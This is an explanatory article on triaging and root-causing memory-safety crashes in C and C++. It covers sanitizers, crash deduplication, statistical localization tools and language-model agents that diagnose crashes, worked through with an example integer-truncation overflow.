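# Crash triage and root-cause analysis of memory-safety bugs by AI systems

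## What a crash is and what triage has to find out

Crash triage is the work that follows when a program fails on some input. Someone runs the program on that input again, looks for earlier reports of the same failure, traces the failure to a mistake in the code, and judges whether an attacker could use that mistake. Programmers have long done this by hand with a debugger. They now also give parts of it to agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools such as a compiler or a debugger and read the output. *Orion* (2025) describes an agent that turns the crashes from a test campaign into reports on their suspected causes.

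Crashes attract interest in large part because they can reveal security vulnerabilities. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not, and a crash is often the first sign of one. According to *MallocSan* (2026), the major operating-system and browser vendors attribute 65–70% of the vulnerabilities reported in recent years to such bugs. Triage is difficult in large part because a crash is a poor guide to where the mistake is.

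### How C and C++ programs use memory, and misuse it

Developers still write kernels, browsers and runtime libraries largely in C and C++, which make the programmer responsible for ensuring that every memory access is valid. Local variables live on the stack, where each running function has its own area that compiler-inserted code releases when the function returns. Data that must outlive the call go on the heap, which the textbook chapter *Interlude* describes as memory "explicitly handled by you, the programmer". The program calls `malloc` with a number of bytes, receives the address of a block of at least that size, and later calls `free` to release the block. The address, stored in a variable, is a pointer. It is only a number, with no record of the block's length or whether the program has freed it, and an ordinary build includes no code to check either.

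*SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018) defines a program as memory-safe if its pointers access only their intended referents, and only while those referents are valid. A pointer's intended referent is the object whose address the program used to derive the pointer.

An access outside the bounds of that object is a spatial violation. The standard case is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer. On the stack, the bytes beyond the end may be another local variable or the return address, which determines where execution continues when the function returns. On the heap, they belong to another block or to the allocator's own bookkeeping. Reading past the end changes nothing in memory but can disclose secrets, as the Heartbleed bug did. An overflow can also stay within its object. Song and colleagues give the example of a record in which a seven-character name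 is immediately followed by a flag that marks administrators; copying eight bytes into the name overwrites the flag.

A temporal violation is an access to an object that no longer exists. In a use after free, the program frees a block but keeps using a pointer to it. Freeing the same block twice is also a temporal violation.

Uninitialized reads and type confusion usually appear alongside these classes. An uninitialized read takes a value from memory that the program has not yet written. That memory mostly holds data left over from its previous use, so a server that sends it to a client may be sending somebody else's data. Type confusion arises in C++ when code converts a pointer to a more specific type than the object has, then reads or writes fields that the object does not contain. C++ has a checked conversion to prevent this, but it is optional and slows the program. Bug reports label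 many of these faults with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weaknesses. *Revelio* (2026) lists out-of-bounds write as CWE-787, out-of-bounds read as CWE-125, use after free as CWE-416, double free as CWE-415 and use of an uninitialized variable as CWE-457.

What happens after a bad memory access depends largely on luck. The C and C++ standards don't define the result, as *Fully Randomized Pointers* (2024) explains, and in practice the program reads or writes whatever is at the address. The operating system ends the program with a segmentation fault only if the program has no memory there. So an out-of-bounds read that stays within the program's own memory causes no crash. Freed memory may already hold a new object, as *CUP* (2017) notes, in which case a use after free accesses the wrong data without a fault. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*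 (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes a stack overflow that replaces one pointer with another valid address, after which the program may run to the end and produce a wrong result.

Even when a failure occurs, its form depends on what is nearby in memory. QNX (2023), which makes an operating system for embedded devices, warns in its documentation that the effect of a heap overrun depends on whether the neighbouring block is in use and which part of the program it belongs to. A program that passed its tests may start to fail because a new release of the runtime library arranges the heap differently.

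### A bug that fails in the wrong place

An example program reads files that consist of a four-byte header, which holds the length of the body, followed by the body. The caller has already checked that the body has the length given in the header. In one such file, that length is 65,552.

```c
struct header {
    uint32_t file_len;   /* body length as written in the file  */
    uint16_t body_len;   /* body length used to size the buffer */
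};

void parse_header(const uint8_t *file, struct header *h) {
    h->file_len = read_u32(file);          /* 65,552 */
    h->body_len = h->file_len;             /* ROOT CAUSE: becomes 16 */
}

uint8_t *read_body(const uint8_t *file, const struct header *h) {
    uint8_t *body = malloc(h->body_len);   /* 16 bytes */
    memcpy(body, file + 4, h->file_len);   /* CRASH SITE, with checks */
    return body;
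}

void close_file(uint8_t *body, uint8_t *names) {
    free(body);
    free(names);                           /* LATE FAILURE, without checks */
}
```

A 16-bit variable can hold numbers up to 65,535. When `parse_header` stores a larger number in one, the variable keeps only the lowest 16 bits, which equal the remainder after division by 65,536. For 65,552, the remainder is 16. The function `read_body` then allocates 16 bytes and copies 65,552 bytes into them, so the last 65,536 bytes go past the end of the buffer.

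MITRE catalogues this kind of mistake as *CWE-197*, numeric truncation error. The entry lists a kernel vulnerability, which attackers have exploited, where a truncated integer led to an undersized buffer and then to an out-of-bounds write. Song and colleagues show a similar bug, CVE-2017-5029, in which the buffer size calculation overflows and the buffer ends up smaller than the data.

Now suppose the program runs without any added checks on a Linux system with the GNU C library (glibc), and `names` is a larger block somewhere in the 64 kilobytes after `body`. If the heap extends far enough, the copy succeeds and overwrites both `names` and the field in front of it, where the allocator keeps that block's size. `free(body)` normally succeeds too. As glibc's *Overview of Malloc* describes, `free` first tries to put a small block in a per-thread cache and, if there is room, returns at once without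 examining the neighbouring blocks. Only `free(names)` reads the damaged size field. If the size is invalid, the library prints a message and aborts the program.

Such messages are common in crash reports. A report in glibc's bug tracker quotes the check behind one of them, "free(): invalid next size (normal)". The code reads the size of the block after the one being freed, and aborts if that size is impossibly small or at least as large as all the memory the allocator holds. Most such checks are heuristic, according to glibc's overview, and corruption "may go unnoticed for some time, or might not be reported at all".

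The crash site is the instruction or source line where the failure is detected, and for this bug it varies. In a build with a sanitizer (checks compiled into the program that stop it when it breaks a memory rule), the crash site is the `memcpy` line. Without one, it is somewhere inside `free`, unless the copy runs past the end of the heap and causes a segmentation fault first. The root cause, the code error without which the failure would not occur, is in `parse_header` in every case. `parse_header` has returned by the time anything fails, so it does not appear in the list of active function calls that a debugger prints at the crash. Someone who reads only the top two or three functions in that list will see correct calls to `free` and miss the error.

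Which part of this bug to call the root cause can be debated. A developer could stop the overflow by widening `body_len` to 32 bits, rejecting long files in `parse_header`, or sizing the buffer from `file_len` in `read_body`. *RCABench* (2023), which presents a platform for comparing root-cause tools, points out that a complex bug can have several root causes if the root cause is defined as the place to fix. The truncation in `parse_header` is the best candidate here because `body_len` is wrong from that line onward, and any other function that relied on it would go wrong too.

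### Too many crashes, and four questions about each

Most crashes that reach a triage queue come from fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed. The term goes back to Miller and colleagues, who in 1990 fed programs streams of random characters. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reached new code. Fuzzers traditionally detect a failure by checking after every run whether a fatal signal ended the program. For the header bug, every sufficiently long file meets this test. The check takes little compute, so a fuzzer can run continuously and unattended.

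The number of crashing inputs is a poor measure of the number of bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), researchers took 57,142 crashing inputs that two fuzzers had produced for `cxxfilt`, a small utility that decodes C++ function names, and ran each one on 812 successive versions of the program. When an input stopped crashing the program, they examined the code change responsible. They compiled every version with sanitizers so that they would not mistake a bug that was still present but no longer caused a crash for a fixed one. Nearly all the inputs traced back to nine bug fixes. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two, and no single fuzzing run found all nine. Somebody who read the inputs in order of arrival would have spent almost all their time on three bugs. The study covers only one program, and the researchers leave open whether others behave alike.

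Surveys divide triage into slightly different tasks. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019) lists uniqueness, reproducibility, root cause and exploitability, while Manès and colleagues leave out root-cause analysis and add input minimization. It makes sense to start with reproducibility, because the later steps are hard to carry out on a crash that nobody can repeat.

To check whether a crash reproduces, an analyst reruns the program on the same input, preferably in the same build. Reproducing the crash also weeds out false alarms. Fuzzers often reach a library through a harness, a small program that passes the generated input to the library's functions, and the fault may lie in the harness rather than the library. To tell the two apart, the agent in *Orion* writes a minimal reproducer and runs it against the library itself.

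Timing is a harder obstacle to reproducing a crash. Concurrency bugs depend on the order in which parallel tasks happen to run. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) examined 6,946 fixed Linux kernel bugs from syzbot, Google's continuous kernel fuzzer, and found that 44.7% of the concurrency bugs had no reproducer, compared with 22.4% of the other bugs. Once a crash does repeat, it is useful to shrink the input or blank out parts of it. In the header example, a tool could replace the whole body with zeros and the buffer would still overflow, which shows the analyst that only the length matters.

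**Is it a duplicate?** *GPTrace* (Herter, 2025) defines deduplication as finding the crashing inputs that share an underlying bug, so that people have less to examine. The obvious method is to group crashes that look alike, but it easily fails on memory corruption. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes a bug in heat press firmware that closely resembles the header bug. The firmware reads a length from a peripheral device and uses it, unchecked, to fill a fixed buffer. An excessive length overwrites many of the variables stored behind the buffer, and the program then crashes in different places depending on which variable it uses next. Two unrelated bugs can also damage the same structure and crash at the same line, in which case grouping them hides one from the developers.

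**What is the root cause?** A developer needs the answer to repair the bug. Finding it means working backwards from the crash site to identify which value was wrong, which code produced it, and whether that code was itself working from a wrong value. The crash at `free(names)` traces back to the damaged size field, then to the copy in `read_body` that damaged it, then to the buffer that was too small for the copy, and finally to `body_len`.

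Bai and colleagues give a rough measure of how far such chains reach in the kernel. In 10.3% of their cases the fix was in a different directory from the crash, and in 4.2% it was in a different subsystem. These displaced bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the others. In one of them, the kernel crashed while parsing the options for mounting a file system, but the defect was in the code that coordinates security modules. Many bugs in the corpus are unrelated to memory, so the figures do not apply directly to memory-safety bugs. The figures also leave out shorter distances. The header bug is two functions away from the place where the program fails, but it would not count as displaced if its functions shared a directory.

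**Could an attacker use it?** Manès and colleagues informally describe exploitability as the likelihood that an adversary could write a practical exploit for the bug behind the crash. A careful answer has to state the conditions it assumes, such as where the program's input comes from. The header bug matters a good deal if the program opens files from strangers, who choose both the length and the bytes that spill over. If the program reads only files it wrote itself, the bug is a reliability problem. Some tools rate a crash by its outward features, which can mislead. About a quarter of the syzbot reports that Bai and colleagues studied showed a benign-looking symptom such as a warning or a hang, and for 10.8% of those the eventual fix changed code relevant to memory safety.

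### Where triage begins and ends

A fuzzer needs to find only one input that makes a program fail, and it can make as many attempts as its computing budget allows. Triage starts from that failure and has to explain it, which repeated attempts alone cannot do. Bai and colleagues surveyed 140 papers and systems and concluded that discovery is the only stage of handling a kernel bug that runs in production without people. Deduplication and severity ranking have automated tools, with known errors. Root-cause analysis still depends on experts. Bai and colleagues call it "the practical throttle on everything downstream", because nobody can write a sound patch for a fault they have not understood. They consider it an open problem whether language models that read execution traces can do this work at the pace of fuzzing.

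The boundary between triage and exploit development is less clear, because the fourth question already touches on exploitation. Bai and colleagues separate the two by purpose. They count an estimate of exploitability as part of triage because it helps decide which bug to fix first, but they exclude building working exploits. An exploit is an input or program that uses a bug to reach an attacker's goal, usually running code of the attacker's choosing. Building one requires controlling what the corruption does and getting past the target system's defences. For the header bug, triage is finished once the report includes the truncation in `parse_header`, the 65,536-byte overflow in `read_body`, and who can supply the file.

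## What sanitizers, stack hashes and statistical methods extract from a crash

Programmers and agents usually start diagnosing a crash from the output of tools that don't use a language model. The most informative output is often a sanitizer's report on the failing run. Other tools group crashing inputs, or compare failing runs with similar runs that don't fail. All of these tools can be tried on the header bug.

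### How AddressSanitizer checks an access

AddressSanitizer (ASan) is the most widely used sanitizer for C and C++. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the tool's two parts: a compiler pass that inserts a check before the program's memory reads and writes, and a run-time library that replaces `malloc` and `free`.

ASan's checks rely on shadow memory, a reserved area that records which bytes the program may access. It has one byte for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. One byte is enough because `malloc` returns addresses that are multiples of eight, so in any aligned group of eight heap bytes, the usable ones come first and only their number varies. A shadow byte of 0 means all eight are usable, a value k from 1 to 7 means only the first k are, and a negative value means none are. Different negative values mark different kinds of forbidden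 memory, such as freed blocks.

To find the shadow byte for an address, the inserted code divides the address by eight and adds a fixed offset. An eight-byte access passes if the shadow byte is zero. For smaller accesses the check is slightly longer:

```c
k = *((addr >> 3) + offset);
if (k != 0 && (addr & 7) + access_size > k)
    report_and_stop(addr);
```

A 13-byte block has the shadow bytes 0 and 5. Its last byte, number 12 counting from zero, is at offset 4 in the second group of eight bytes. For a one-byte read there, the offset plus the read size is 4 + 1 = 5, which does not exceed the shadow byte 5, so the read goes ahead. For byte 13 the sum is 6, and the program stops. If the shadow byte `k` is negative, every such sum exceeds it, so the program always stops.

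ASan's `malloc` leaves gaps on both sides of each block and marks them as forbidden, or "poisoned", because ASan would catch few overflows if blocks were adjacent. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) calls these gaps redzones. The compiler puts similar gaps around local arrays and global variables. When the program frees a block, ASan poisons all of it and places it in quarantine, a queue that delays its reuse by `malloc`. If the program uses the block during that time, ASan finds a negative shadow byte and detects the error, whereas without quarantine the program might access another allocation's data.

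On a standard set of benchmark programs, Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% with AddressSanitizer (ASan), with 3.4 times the memory use. They switched off the quarantine and used small redzones, so the overhead is higher with the default settings, but it is still low enough for continuous testing. In its first ten months on the Chromium browser, ASan detected over 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 heap use-after-frees.

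### The report on the header bug

In an ASan build, the header bug fails in `read_body`, before the oversized copy writes anything. The report would look like this, shortened and with invented addresses. Its line numbers count from the top of the earlier listing, which omits the caller, `main`.

```text
==4121==ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x602000000020
    at pc 0x0000004c31f7 bp 0x7ffd5c1e9a10 sp 0x7ffd5c1e91c0
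WRITE of size 65552 at 0x602000000020 thread T0
    #0 in __asan_memcpy
    #1 in read_body reader.c:13
    #2 in main reader.c:41
0x602000000020 is located 0 bytes after 16-byte region
    [0x602000000010,0x602000000020)
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in read_body reader.c:12
    #2 in main reader.c:41
SUMMARY: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow reader.c:13 in read_body
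Shadow bytes around the buggy address:
=>0x602000000000: fa fa 00 00[fa]fa fa fa
```

The number 4121 is the process ID. The type of error and the first forbidden address follow it. ASan infers the type from the shadow value for that address. A heap redzone yields `heap-buffer-overflow`, and freed memory yields `heap-use-after-free`, which Serebryany (2011) showed in a sample report in an early presentation of the tool. The values `pc`, `bp` and `sp` give the current instruction and the bounds of the current stack frame, and are useful mainly in a debugger.

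The next line shows the type and length of the access, here a write of 65,552 bytes by the main thread. The stack trace below it lists the function calls active at that moment, newest first. Frame 0 is ASan's replacement for `memcpy`, so the program's own code begins at frame 1, line 13.

The report then gives the position of the forbidden address relative to the nearest block. Here the address is immediately after a 16-byte block allocated on line 12. For a use after free, the report would also include a stack trace for the call that freed the block, since the library saves the call stack at every `malloc` and `free`. The summary repeats the error type and gives the first frame from the program's own code. In the last line, the two `00` bytes represent the block's 16 usable bytes, `fa` marks heap redzone, and the brackets enclose the shadow byte that failed the check.

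An experienced reader can guess that a length passed through a 16-bit variable, because the copy exceeds the block by 65,536 bytes, which is 2 to the power of 16. But neither `parse_header` nor line 8, where the truncation happens, appears in the report.

### What a sanitizer misses

ASan can stop only accesses that land in poisoned memory. When one field of a record overflows into the next, as when the seven-character name spills into an administrator flag, the access stays inside a single block. The shadow bytes for that block all permit access, so no check fails.

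An access can also jump over the redzone. In an example from Serebryany and colleagues, a program allocates 100 bytes, then 1,000 bytes, and writes at offset 500 from the start of the smaller block. That address may lie inside the larger block, where writing is allowed. Wider redzones reduce this risk but use more memory. A use after free can also go undetected once the block has left the quarantine, which held 256 megabytes by default in 2012. If the program frees enough other memory first, `malloc` may reallocate the block, and the old pointer then points to valid memory again.

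The 2012 version could have missed the header bug because, for a long `memcpy`, it checked only the first and last bytes of the range. The last byte of this copy lies 65,536 bytes beyond the buffer and could easily fall in another live block. Current versions check the whole range.

Another gap is that ASan doesn't check memory accesses the compiler adds late. ASan inserts its checks at the end of LLVM's optimization stage, before the compiler generates machine code. Accesses that the code generator adds after that, such as those that save a register on the stack, get no check. If the code generator mistakenly emits an access to the wrong address, ASan may therefore not catch it. ASan also doesn't check accesses in libraries compiled without it, except in common functions such as `memcpy`, which its run-time library replaces.

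Even when it works perfectly, ASan reports the first forbidden access, not the error that led to it. Line 8 of the header example writes a wrong two-byte number to a field, but ASan doesn't report it because the function is allowed to write there. With a type confusion, the reported access can be even further from the error. *AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel et al., 2020) describes a crash in mruby, a Ruby interpreter, where a two-line script makes an exception type an alias for the string type. When the interpreter later raises that exception, it treats the length of a string, 32, as a pointer and crashes on dereferencing it. Rebuilding mruby with ASan gave no new information, since the crash stayed in the same place, far from the missing type check.

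A stack trace may point to the wrong program. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows an ASan trace from a crash in libaom, a video library, that was caused by the harness. The harness had allocated memory for an image with reduced colour resolution and then declared the image to be full resolution. But the trace has six library functions between the failing `memcpy` and the harness at the bottom, so the bug looks like a miscalculation deep in the encoder. An earlier tool, which asked a language model to judge the crash from the trace and a summary of the library's documentation, attributed the crash to the library.

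Two other sanitizers cover errors that ASan does not detect. MemorySanitizer keeps a shadow bit for every bit of memory to record whether the program has initialized it, and stops the program when it uses an uninitialized value. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) checks for operations that the language standards leave undefined, such as signed arithmetic overflow. By default it would not report line 8, because the standards define the result of storing a large unsigned number in a smaller unsigned variable. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, has an optional check for this kind of lossy conversion. With that check enabled, the report would include line 8, the root cause, but the check also produces unwanted reports because many programs truncate numbers on purpose.

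### Grouping crashes by stack trace and by coverage

Tools usually deduplicate crashes with a stack hash. The tool takes the top few frames of the stack trace, commonly three to five, reduces each to its source location, and hashes the list into a single number. It then groups inputs that share a number.

Stack hashing works well for the header bug in an ASan build. Every oversized file fails in the `memcpy` on line 13 with the same callers, so they all share one hash. In an ordinary build the crash site varies, so the same bug would get at least two hashes.

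In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues give a small example in which stack hashing can count one bug as two or merge two bugs into one. A function `format` damages a string and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, call `format`. Hashing the top three frames gives the correct result, because they contain only `output`, `prepare` and `format`. Hashing five frames includes `f` or `g`, so the one bug is counted as two. With two frames, a different buggy function that also damages a string before calling `prepare` would get the same hash as `format`. No single depth is right for all programs. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) warns that stack hashing also fails when an overflow has corrupted the stack from which the debugger reads the frames.

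The fuzzer AFL groups crashes by coverage instead. It records which jumps between blocks of code each run takes, and treats a crash as new if the run took a jump that no earlier crash took, or skipped one that all earlier crashes took. AFL therefore counts one bug twice if two routes reach it. For example, if the file reader printed an optional comment before copying the body, files with and without a comment would look like different crashes. AFL also merges different bugs, mostly late in a campaign. After thousands of crashes, nearly every jump has occurred in some crash and few have occurred in all of them, so AFL may discard an input that triggers a rare new bug because it meets neither condition.

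The ground truth for `cxxfilt`, where nine bug fixes accounted for almost all of 57,142 crashing inputs, made it possible to measure these errors. AFL's rule had classified every one of those inputs as unique, which overstates the number of bugs more than 6,000 times. Klees and colleagues then computed stack hashes from the top three frames of each input's ASan trace. They got 595 hashes for the nine bugs, 66 times too many. The errors varied widely from bug to bug:

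| Bug | Crashing inputs | Distinct hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bug H is the ideal case, with one hash for 568 inputs. Bug B would have appeared in a triage queue as 362 separate bugs. For a security team, bug G is the worst result, because only two inputs triggered it and both have hashes that also belong to crashes from other bugs. A tool that keeps one input per hash could have discarded all evidence of it. About 16% of all hashes were shared between bugs.

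The counting method also affected comparisons between fuzzers. When Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version, AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more actual bugs, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). For programs other than `cxxfilt`, they cite a study by van Tonder and others, which found that both stack hashes and coverage overcounted bugs, although its inputs were mutations of known crashes rather than the output of a normal fuzzing campaign.

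Current tools match traces less strictly than a stack hash does. CASR, an open-source crash-analysis tool that also assigns each crash a severity class, strips sanitizer and standard-library frames from the trace and removes exact duplicates. It then clusters the remaining reports by trace similarity, giving more weight to frames near the top. In the `format` example, this could group the traces through `f` and `g` together again, but it could not separate two bugs that damage the same string, because their traces near the crash are the same. The language-model agent in *Orion* also has the source code when it decides which crashes share a bug.

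### Finding the cause by comparing runs

Statistical localization compares runs that crash with runs that don't. If one file crashes the program and a nearly identical file does not, the difference between the two runs should help identify the cause. With hundreds of files of each kind, a tool can look for the condition that best separates them. *RCABench* gives an example from the image library LibTIFF, where the program crashes when a variable called `count` is four. The condition "count == 4" is a predicate, a statement about the program's state that is true or false in a given run.

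AURORA, built by Blazytko and colleagues, needs the program and one crashing input. It first generates similar inputs with a fuzzer, which repeatedly makes small changes to the file, keeps working on the versions that still crash, and saves those that don't. Two hours of fuzzing gave enough variety for most programs, but interpreters and other programs with strict input formats needed twelve.

AURORA then runs each file and records the smallest and largest values that each instruction in the main program writes to registers and memory, as well as the jumps taken. From these records it generates around 1,000 predicates per instruction. A predicate may be that a value was below some constant, that the program jumped to a certain address, or that an arithmetic operation overflowed.

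Each predicate counts as a prediction: if it is true, the run should crash. Let Cf be the number of crashing runs that the predicate gets wrong and Ct the number it gets right. Nf and Nt are the same counts for the clean runs. The score is

```text
θ = 1/2 × ( Cf / (Cf + Ct)  +  Nf / (Nf + Nt) )
score = 2 × | θ − 0.5 |
```

θ is the average of the two error rates. Suppose the fuzzer has made 200 variants of the 65,552-byte file, 100 that crash the program and 100 that don't, and 30 of the non-crashing files have bodies longer than 40,000 bytes.

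| Predicate | Cf | Ct | Nf | Nt | θ | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| length above 65,535 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| length above 40,000 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| `read_body` was called | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The length condition perfectly separates the crashing runs from the non-crashing ones. The call to `read_body` happens in every run, so it doesn't help distinguish them. AURORA drops predicates that score below 0.9, so it would drop both this call and the condition with 40,000.

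The score uses an absolute value because a predicate that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. AURORA's numerical predicates all have the form "value below c", where c comes from the recorded values. If the shortest crashing length was 65,552, AURORA would test "length below 65,552". This is false in every crashing run and true in every clean one, so θ is 1, the score is again 1, and AURORA reverses the predicate to "length at least 65,552". The exact boundary of 65,536 would appear only if one of the files had that length.

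Averaging the separate error rates for crashing and clean inputs also matters when one group is much larger than the other. For one mruby bug, the fuzzer produced 120 crashing inputs and 2,708 clean ones. A predicate that is never true would be wrong only on the 120 crashing inputs, so a single error rate over all 2,828 runs would give this useless predicate a score of 0.92, which passes the threshold. Averaging the two rates gives it a score of 0.

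Many instructions between the cause and the crash tend to have high-scoring predicates, so AURORA breaks ties by listing first the predicates that become true earliest in the run. For the header bug, the top entry would probably be the caller's length check, which is correct code. The line in `parse_header` that stores `file_len` would come next. The line after that, which contains the bug, might score badly because both crashing and clean files can leave any value from 0 to 65,535 in `body_len`. An analyst could learn from the list that long files crash the program, and would be within a line of the error. They would still have to notice that a 16-bit field cannot hold the length.

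Blazytko and colleagues tested AURORA on 25 bugs in programs such as Python, Perl and Bash. They counted how many source lines an analyst would have to read down the list to reach the place that the developers later fixed. They could not do this for one bug, whose fix rewrote about 500 lines. For the other 24, the median was five lines, and for eight of them the first line was the right one. In `screen`, a terminal program, up to 28 million instructions ran between the location of the fix and the crash. The mruby type confusion needed 15 lines. The decisive predicate was that a certain value was below 17, and mruby numbers its string type 16 and its exception type 18. An expert had needed several days to find that bug.

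The line count somewhat overstates how well the method works, since it assumes that the analyst recognises the faulty line on reaching it. The worst case was another type confusion, in Python, where the analyst would have had to read 141 lines. Of the 50 best predicates for that bug, 43 were unrelated to it. Blazytko and colleagues attribute most such false leads to a lack of variety among the neighbouring inputs. Random changes to a script rarely produce a different valid script. The method also requires that fuzzing can reproduce the bug, which rules out many failures in heavily concurrent systems. It is slow too, taking up to 17 hours for a single crash, 12 of them spent generating inputs.

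*BENZENE* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) aims both to produce better neighbours and to reduce the running time. Its example is an overflow in PHP's image functions, where the program allocates room for one colour and then writes far beyond it. To produce a neighbour that doesn't crash, a fuzzer would have to change the PHP script so that it registers enough colours, and random changes will almost never do that. BENZENE instead changes the program's state while it runs. Just before PHP computes the buffer size, BENZENE replaces the 1 in a register with 255, and the program finishes normally. Among many such altered runs, it favours those that follow nearly the same path as the crash, then scores predicates with AURORA's formula. In the header example, replacing the 16 with 65,552 just before the call to `malloc` would also prevent the crash, which would show that the crash depends on the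 allocation size.

Park and colleagues, who developed BENZENE, report that it identified the location of the root cause in 93.3% of 60 real vulnerabilities. They also report that it ran 8.1 times faster than AURORA on average and used about a ninth of the memory. Unlike fuzzing, BENZENE can put the program into a state that no real input could produce by changing a register. If the program doesn't crash from that state, the result may point to a condition that has little to do with the bug.

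Both systems return a ranked list of places and conditions, and the analyst has to work out how one led to the next. *KernelRCA* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs those links for Linux kernel bugs. It traces selected instructions and links those that contributed to the failure into a chain, through the function calls and data that connect them. Its developers used it to diagnose 54 memory corruptions and found its output better than that of KASAN, the kernel's counterpart to ASan. In a user study, the chains made the bugs significantly easier to understand and fix.

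## How a language-model agent diagnoses a crash

After the sanitizer and the statistical tools have run, someone still has to read the code. For the header bug, ASan stops the program at the `memcpy` on line 13, but the error is on line 8, in a function that has already returned. An agent tries to trace the crash back to the error through a series of tool calls. The model receives the crash report and a list of tools and calls one of them, for example to read a stretch of source code or run a debugger. The scaffold (the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and limits) runs the tool and adds the output to the model's context, the text that the model can take into account at once. The model then makes its next call, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a diagnosis or reaches a limit on steps or money.

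### The loop on the header bug

Suppose an agent has the crashing file, the source code and an ASan build. A good run might start with the ASan report, which shows a write of 65,552 bytes into a 16-byte block, with the copy on line 13 and the allocation on line 12. The agent reads both lines and finds that line 12 takes the buffer size from `body_len`, while line 13 takes the copy length from `file_len`. Both fields describe the same body and should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

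Malformed files often contain a wrong length, so the agent suspects `file_len` and checks the file's size with one command. The file is 65,556 bytes long, which is the four-byte header plus 65,552. `file_len` is therefore correct, and the agent has to revise its hypothesis. It then traces `body_len` backwards. A text search finds the name on three lines: the declaration as a 16-bit integer, the assignment on line 8, and the allocation. The agent now hypothesizes that line 8 stores 65,552 in a field that can hold at most 65,535, so the stored value wraps around to 16.

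So far the agent has only read code. To test the hypothesis, it needs a prediction that the crash report doesn't already contain. One prediction is that `file_len` is 65,552 and `body_len` is 16 after line 8 runs, which the agent can check by setting a breakpoint on line 9 and printing both. Another is that a body of 65,535 bytes loads normally and one of 65,536 bytes crashes the program. A short script can produce both files, and few other explanations would put the boundary at exactly that number.

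The agent can also widen `body_len` to 32 bits, rebuild the program and rerun it. If the crash disappears, that supports the hypothesis only weakly, because changing line 13 to copy `body_len` bytes would also stop the crash. The program would then load just 16 bytes of a 65,552-byte body. The final report should therefore give the observed values along with the faulty line, so a reader can check the chain from line 8 to line 13.

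In larger programs it helps to record the run. The debugger rr saves one execution and replays it identically, with the same addresses and thread order, and it can run the replay backwards. An agent could stop at the crash, set a watchpoint on `body_len` and run in reverse to the instruction that last wrote the field. For the header bug, a text search is just as quick. But if forty functions wrote to that field, the search would return all forty, while the recording would lead to the one that wrote the bad value in this run. Coverage data shows only which lines ran, but that lets the agent discard any explanation that depends on code that never ran.

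### Where a run goes wrong

The simplest failure is to stop at the crash site. For the header bug, the agent would report a missing bounds check before the `memcpy`. That describes line 13 accurately enough, but a developer who only added that check would leave the truncation in place.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) studied the failures of PatchAgent, a repair agent that reads the sanitizer report and browses the source code but gathers no other evidence from the running program. They gave it ten attempts at each bug and examined the 24 bugs it never patched. In nine, it never looked at the code that the developers later changed. In another nine, it looked at the right line but edited something else. In the last six, it worked on the right line but could not write a working patch.

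They also describe individual runs by Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, using the model GPT-5.2. One was on libxml2, an XML parser. After certain errors, a function called `xmlHaltParser` sets the parser's read position to the start of a one-byte string. Another function then moves the position back by one, to before the string, and its caller crashes when it reads from there. Codex traced the crash back to the line that moves the position, searched for similar lines, found none, and concluded that the bug was confined to that line. It never opened `xmlHaltParser`, although the sanitizer report named the file that contains it.

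The same run shows how an agent can invent a constraint. Codex's patch guards the faulty line only when the parser is in its end-of-file state. Nothing in the code guarantees that the parser is in that state when it reaches the line, so other paths remain unprotected. An agent could easily make a similar mistake with the header bug. The caller checks that the body's length matches the length given in the header, and an agent could misread this as a check that the length is small.

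In a run on the audio library libsndfile, Codex worked out early that the size of a data block, minus a short preamble, must be a multiple of four bytes per channel, and that the program should reject files that break this rule. It then read the encoder, a helper function and the code for seeking within a file. Its final patch left out the divisibility rule and only guarded the individual writes at the crash site. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant code that had accumulated in the context. They chose these examples to motivate their own system, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

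### One prompt or an agent

If the crash report and the code it names are enough for a diagnosis, a single request to a model would do, and the agent's loop would waste money. Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* by comparing a single prompt with an agent on 492 crash reports from eight Java systems, including Hadoop and Hive. Java checks memory accesses itself, so these crashes are mostly uncaught exceptions, not memory-safety bugs. Both approaches used GPT-4o-mini. The single prompt contained the report and the source of every method in the stack trace. The agent started from the method that threw the exception and could request that method's callers and callees, one at a time, until it had an explanation.

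In 198 cases (40.2%), the single prompt named a method that the developers later changed, and the agent did so in 212 (43.1%). Both succeeded in 169 cases, which leaves 43 that only the agent got right and 29 that only the single prompt did. The agent cost about one cent per report, twice as much as the single prompt.

Al Fahim and colleagues compare both with a text search that uses the original report as its query, which ranked a correct method first for 10.6% of the crashes. That comparison favors the models, because they could list several candidate methods and got credit if any one was right, while the search was judged only on its top result. The search's top five results contained a correct method in 23.0% of cases, still well below 40%.

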